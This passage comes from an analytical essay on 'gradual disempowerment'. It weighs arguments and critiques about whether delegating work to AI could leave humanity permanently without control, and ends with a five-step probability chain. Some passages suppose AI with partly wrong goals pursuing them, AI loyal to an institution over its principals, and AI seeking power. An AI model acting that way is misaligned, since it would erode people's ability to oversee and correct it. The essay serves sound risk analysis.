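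These proposals partly answer the competition premise. If developers and governments can agree on a wait, competition doesn't make every further step inevitable. However, a wait between models doesn't reduce the number of requests for managers who already get more than they can read. It only gives their companies a few more months to reorganize before the next model arrives.

### Owners, consumers and voters

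Even if companies hand decisions to AI, people might keep control through what they own, what they buy and how they vote. Kulveit and colleagues doubt these checks will hold, because each can undermine the others. A company that profits from replacing people can spend the profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades to protect its sales.

Trying to fix one system can also strain another. If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. People would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their taxes. This would give the state more power over them and less reason to do what they want.

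The researcher Tom Davidson is not convinced by this argument. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he grants that people may stop earning wages but points out that some people will still own the companies, the land and the computers. Income that used to go to workers would go to these owners, so it would still go to people. AI could invest their money for them, and governments could tax whatever AI systems earned on their own behalf. If people have most of the money, they also decide which films, news and ideas sell.

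This keeps income with people but changes how it is divided among them. Suppose 100 people share an income of $100. Wages make up $60, split equally, and capital brings in the other $40. Ten people own 90 percent of the capital, so those ten people receive $42 in total and the other 90 receive $58. If wages disappear and all $100 comes from capital, the ten receive $90 and the other 90 receive $10, so the majority's share falls by more than four fifths.

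Davidson accepts this and calls it a concentration of power, which he distinguishes from everyone losing power. He finds it hard to see how the leaders of the United States, China and the largest AI companies would lose control if their AI did what they wanted. There are few of them, they deal with one another repeatedly, and truthful AI advisers could warn them what was coming. He guesses that humans losing all control despite reliable AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

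Defenders of the argument reply that formal power doesn't guarantee real power. The British tax office still collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how much it collects or how it is spent. An AI that works for a ministry might likewise put the ministry's interests above the minister's. But the history of the monarchy is also evidence against the idea that power is lost quietly, because Charles I was defeated in a civil war and executed before Parliament got its way.

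Ownership can also work without much understanding. In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, one reader agrees that shareholders know very little about what their companies do, but sees no massive gap between shareholders' interests and how companies behave. That is true today, when managers are people whom a court can punish and a rival can replace. It is less clear who would notice a gap if AI ran the company, wrote the report to shareholders and advised them how to vote on it.

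The reply about consumers is stronger. Davidson assumes that people will pay for culture that is good for them, but Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes what people want. If AI produces most of what people read and watch, they could choose freely and still drift towards whatever AI systems promote. Davidson expects people who resist harmful content to do visibly better, so that others copy them. That may happen with a habit that ruins someone within a year, but it is unlikely when the harm takes a generation to appear.

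Davidson also tries to build the best version of the argument, and finds it more convincing than he expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies and several rival blocs compete, and people gain an advantage over one another by using AI that partly pursues its own goals. They adopt beliefs that justify this, such as that nobody needs to care what happens in 20 years, and prefer AI that doesn't give unwelcome warnings. An individual's share of power may grow while humanity's share shrinks. This version requires AI whose goals are somewhat wrong, and Davidson suspects the goals wouldn't stay wrong for long, because people would have millions of AI researchers working to correct them.

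### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that the gradual scenarios leave out society's reaction. He says Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the problem worse but almost none that slows it down. People who lose their jobs or influence tend to organize. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. The people AI threatens now are often highly skilled, so they may organize better than the textile workers did.

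He also expects countries to diverge rather than all move towards the same result, because the European Union protects workers more than the United States does, and the Chinese government controls both companies and public debate more tightly. He proposes that a "social singularity" could come first, in which people react so strongly to the expected arrival of very advanced AI that they change how it develops, or stop it. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, similarly complain that predictions of a transformed society often contain only a crude picture of social institutions.

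The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They do ask why people wouldn't notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would resist and that fixing one institution would strain another. They also expect AI to make police and armies powerful enough to stop a protest before it grows. But they don't explain who would fight whom, or why governments facing angry voters would keep siding with the companies.

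Jedlička's examples also have a weakness, because he concedes that the machine breakers had little lasting effect. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If premise 2 is true, strikers have less power as AI improves, and the same protest might succeed in 2027 and fail in 2040. Resistance is a good reason to doubt that the decline will be smooth, but it protects people only if it comes early enough and leads to laws or institutions that don't depend on anyone's labor. Jedlička doesn't rule out disempowerment, and he allows that the gradual scenarios could hold for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

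### When delegation becomes loss

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe a sequence in which people transfer important authority to AI, then lose meaningful influence, and then lose any realistic means of restoring it. The loss is permanent only after the last step, and each step needs its own evidence. They stress that delegating a decision is different from losing control of it, since people who delegate may still be able to overrule the AI, replace it or change the institution that uses it.

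A right to take decisions back isn't always enough, however. Suppose the invoicing company's agents do the work of 30 people. The owners can switch the agents off at any moment, but hiring and training 30 people would take six months, and most customers would leave within two weeks. If the owners can move the work to another vendor's agents in three days, they can leave their current vendor, but they still depend on AI. They could find out how dependent they are by running one department without agents for a week each year.

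A whole country could have the same problem, with nobody left outside to hire. But societies sometimes reverse arrangements even at great expense, and a gradual loss would leave more time for this than a sudden one. Davidson argues that people can respond to such problems as they appear, when they will understand them much better and have AI to help. Kulveit and colleagues fear that the loss would weaken the institutions people would use to respond. Both could be right at different times, because a country may come to understand the problem better as it loses the power to solve it.

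Davidson also objects to treating every handover as a loss. People can be selfish and incompetent, and AI that really served them might give them more control over their lives. For example, someone who can't follow a new tax law has little influence over it. An AI adviser that read every draft, explained what it would cost them and wrote to their representative might give them more influence than voters have ever had.

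Kulveit and colleagues include loyal AI delegates of this kind among their own remedies. But companies and governments will have them too. If a tenant's adviser spends $5 on computing to dispute a rent increase and the landlord's spends $5,000, the landlord will probably have the better case. Money already buys better lawyers, but the human brain limits how much better even an expensive lawyer can be. A tenant who insists on understanding every move will also be slower than a landlord who doesn't, so the competition premise applies to individuals too.

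A government could give every citizen an equally capable adviser and limit what the landlord may use. That might work well, but the tenant's influence would then depend on the government keeping its promise.

### From overloaded managers to a disempowered humanity

A director who approves 72 proposals a day without reading them has lost real authority over them. Five more things have to happen for humanity to lose control permanently, and none of them follows from the overload alone.

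1. **The loss reaches goals.** People stop deciding what the work is for, as well as how agents do it. A company can give up every approval and still choose its own business.
2. **The results go against what people want.** If AI chooses what well-informed people would have chosen, they have found a good deputy. The harm comes when its choices differ in ways that matter and nobody corrects them.
3. **It happens almost everywhere.** Governments and companies in rival countries all go the same way, because caution costs them more than it saves and agreements to slow down fail.
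4. **The other checks fail too.** Owners, customers, voters, courts and strikers lose the power to correct what managers no longer examine. If only the owners keep it, the result is a concentration of power.
5. **Nobody can reverse it.** People no longer have the skills, money or institutions to take decisions back, even when they realize what they have lost.

If each of these five steps has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have happened, overload would lead to permanent disempowerment about 33 percent of the time. If each chance is 50 percent, the figure is about 3 percent. Nobody has measured these chances, so two people who differ moderately about each step can differ tenfold about the result. The calculation also covers only this route. A small group could use AI to seize power, or an AI could seek power itself, even if managers kept up with approvals.
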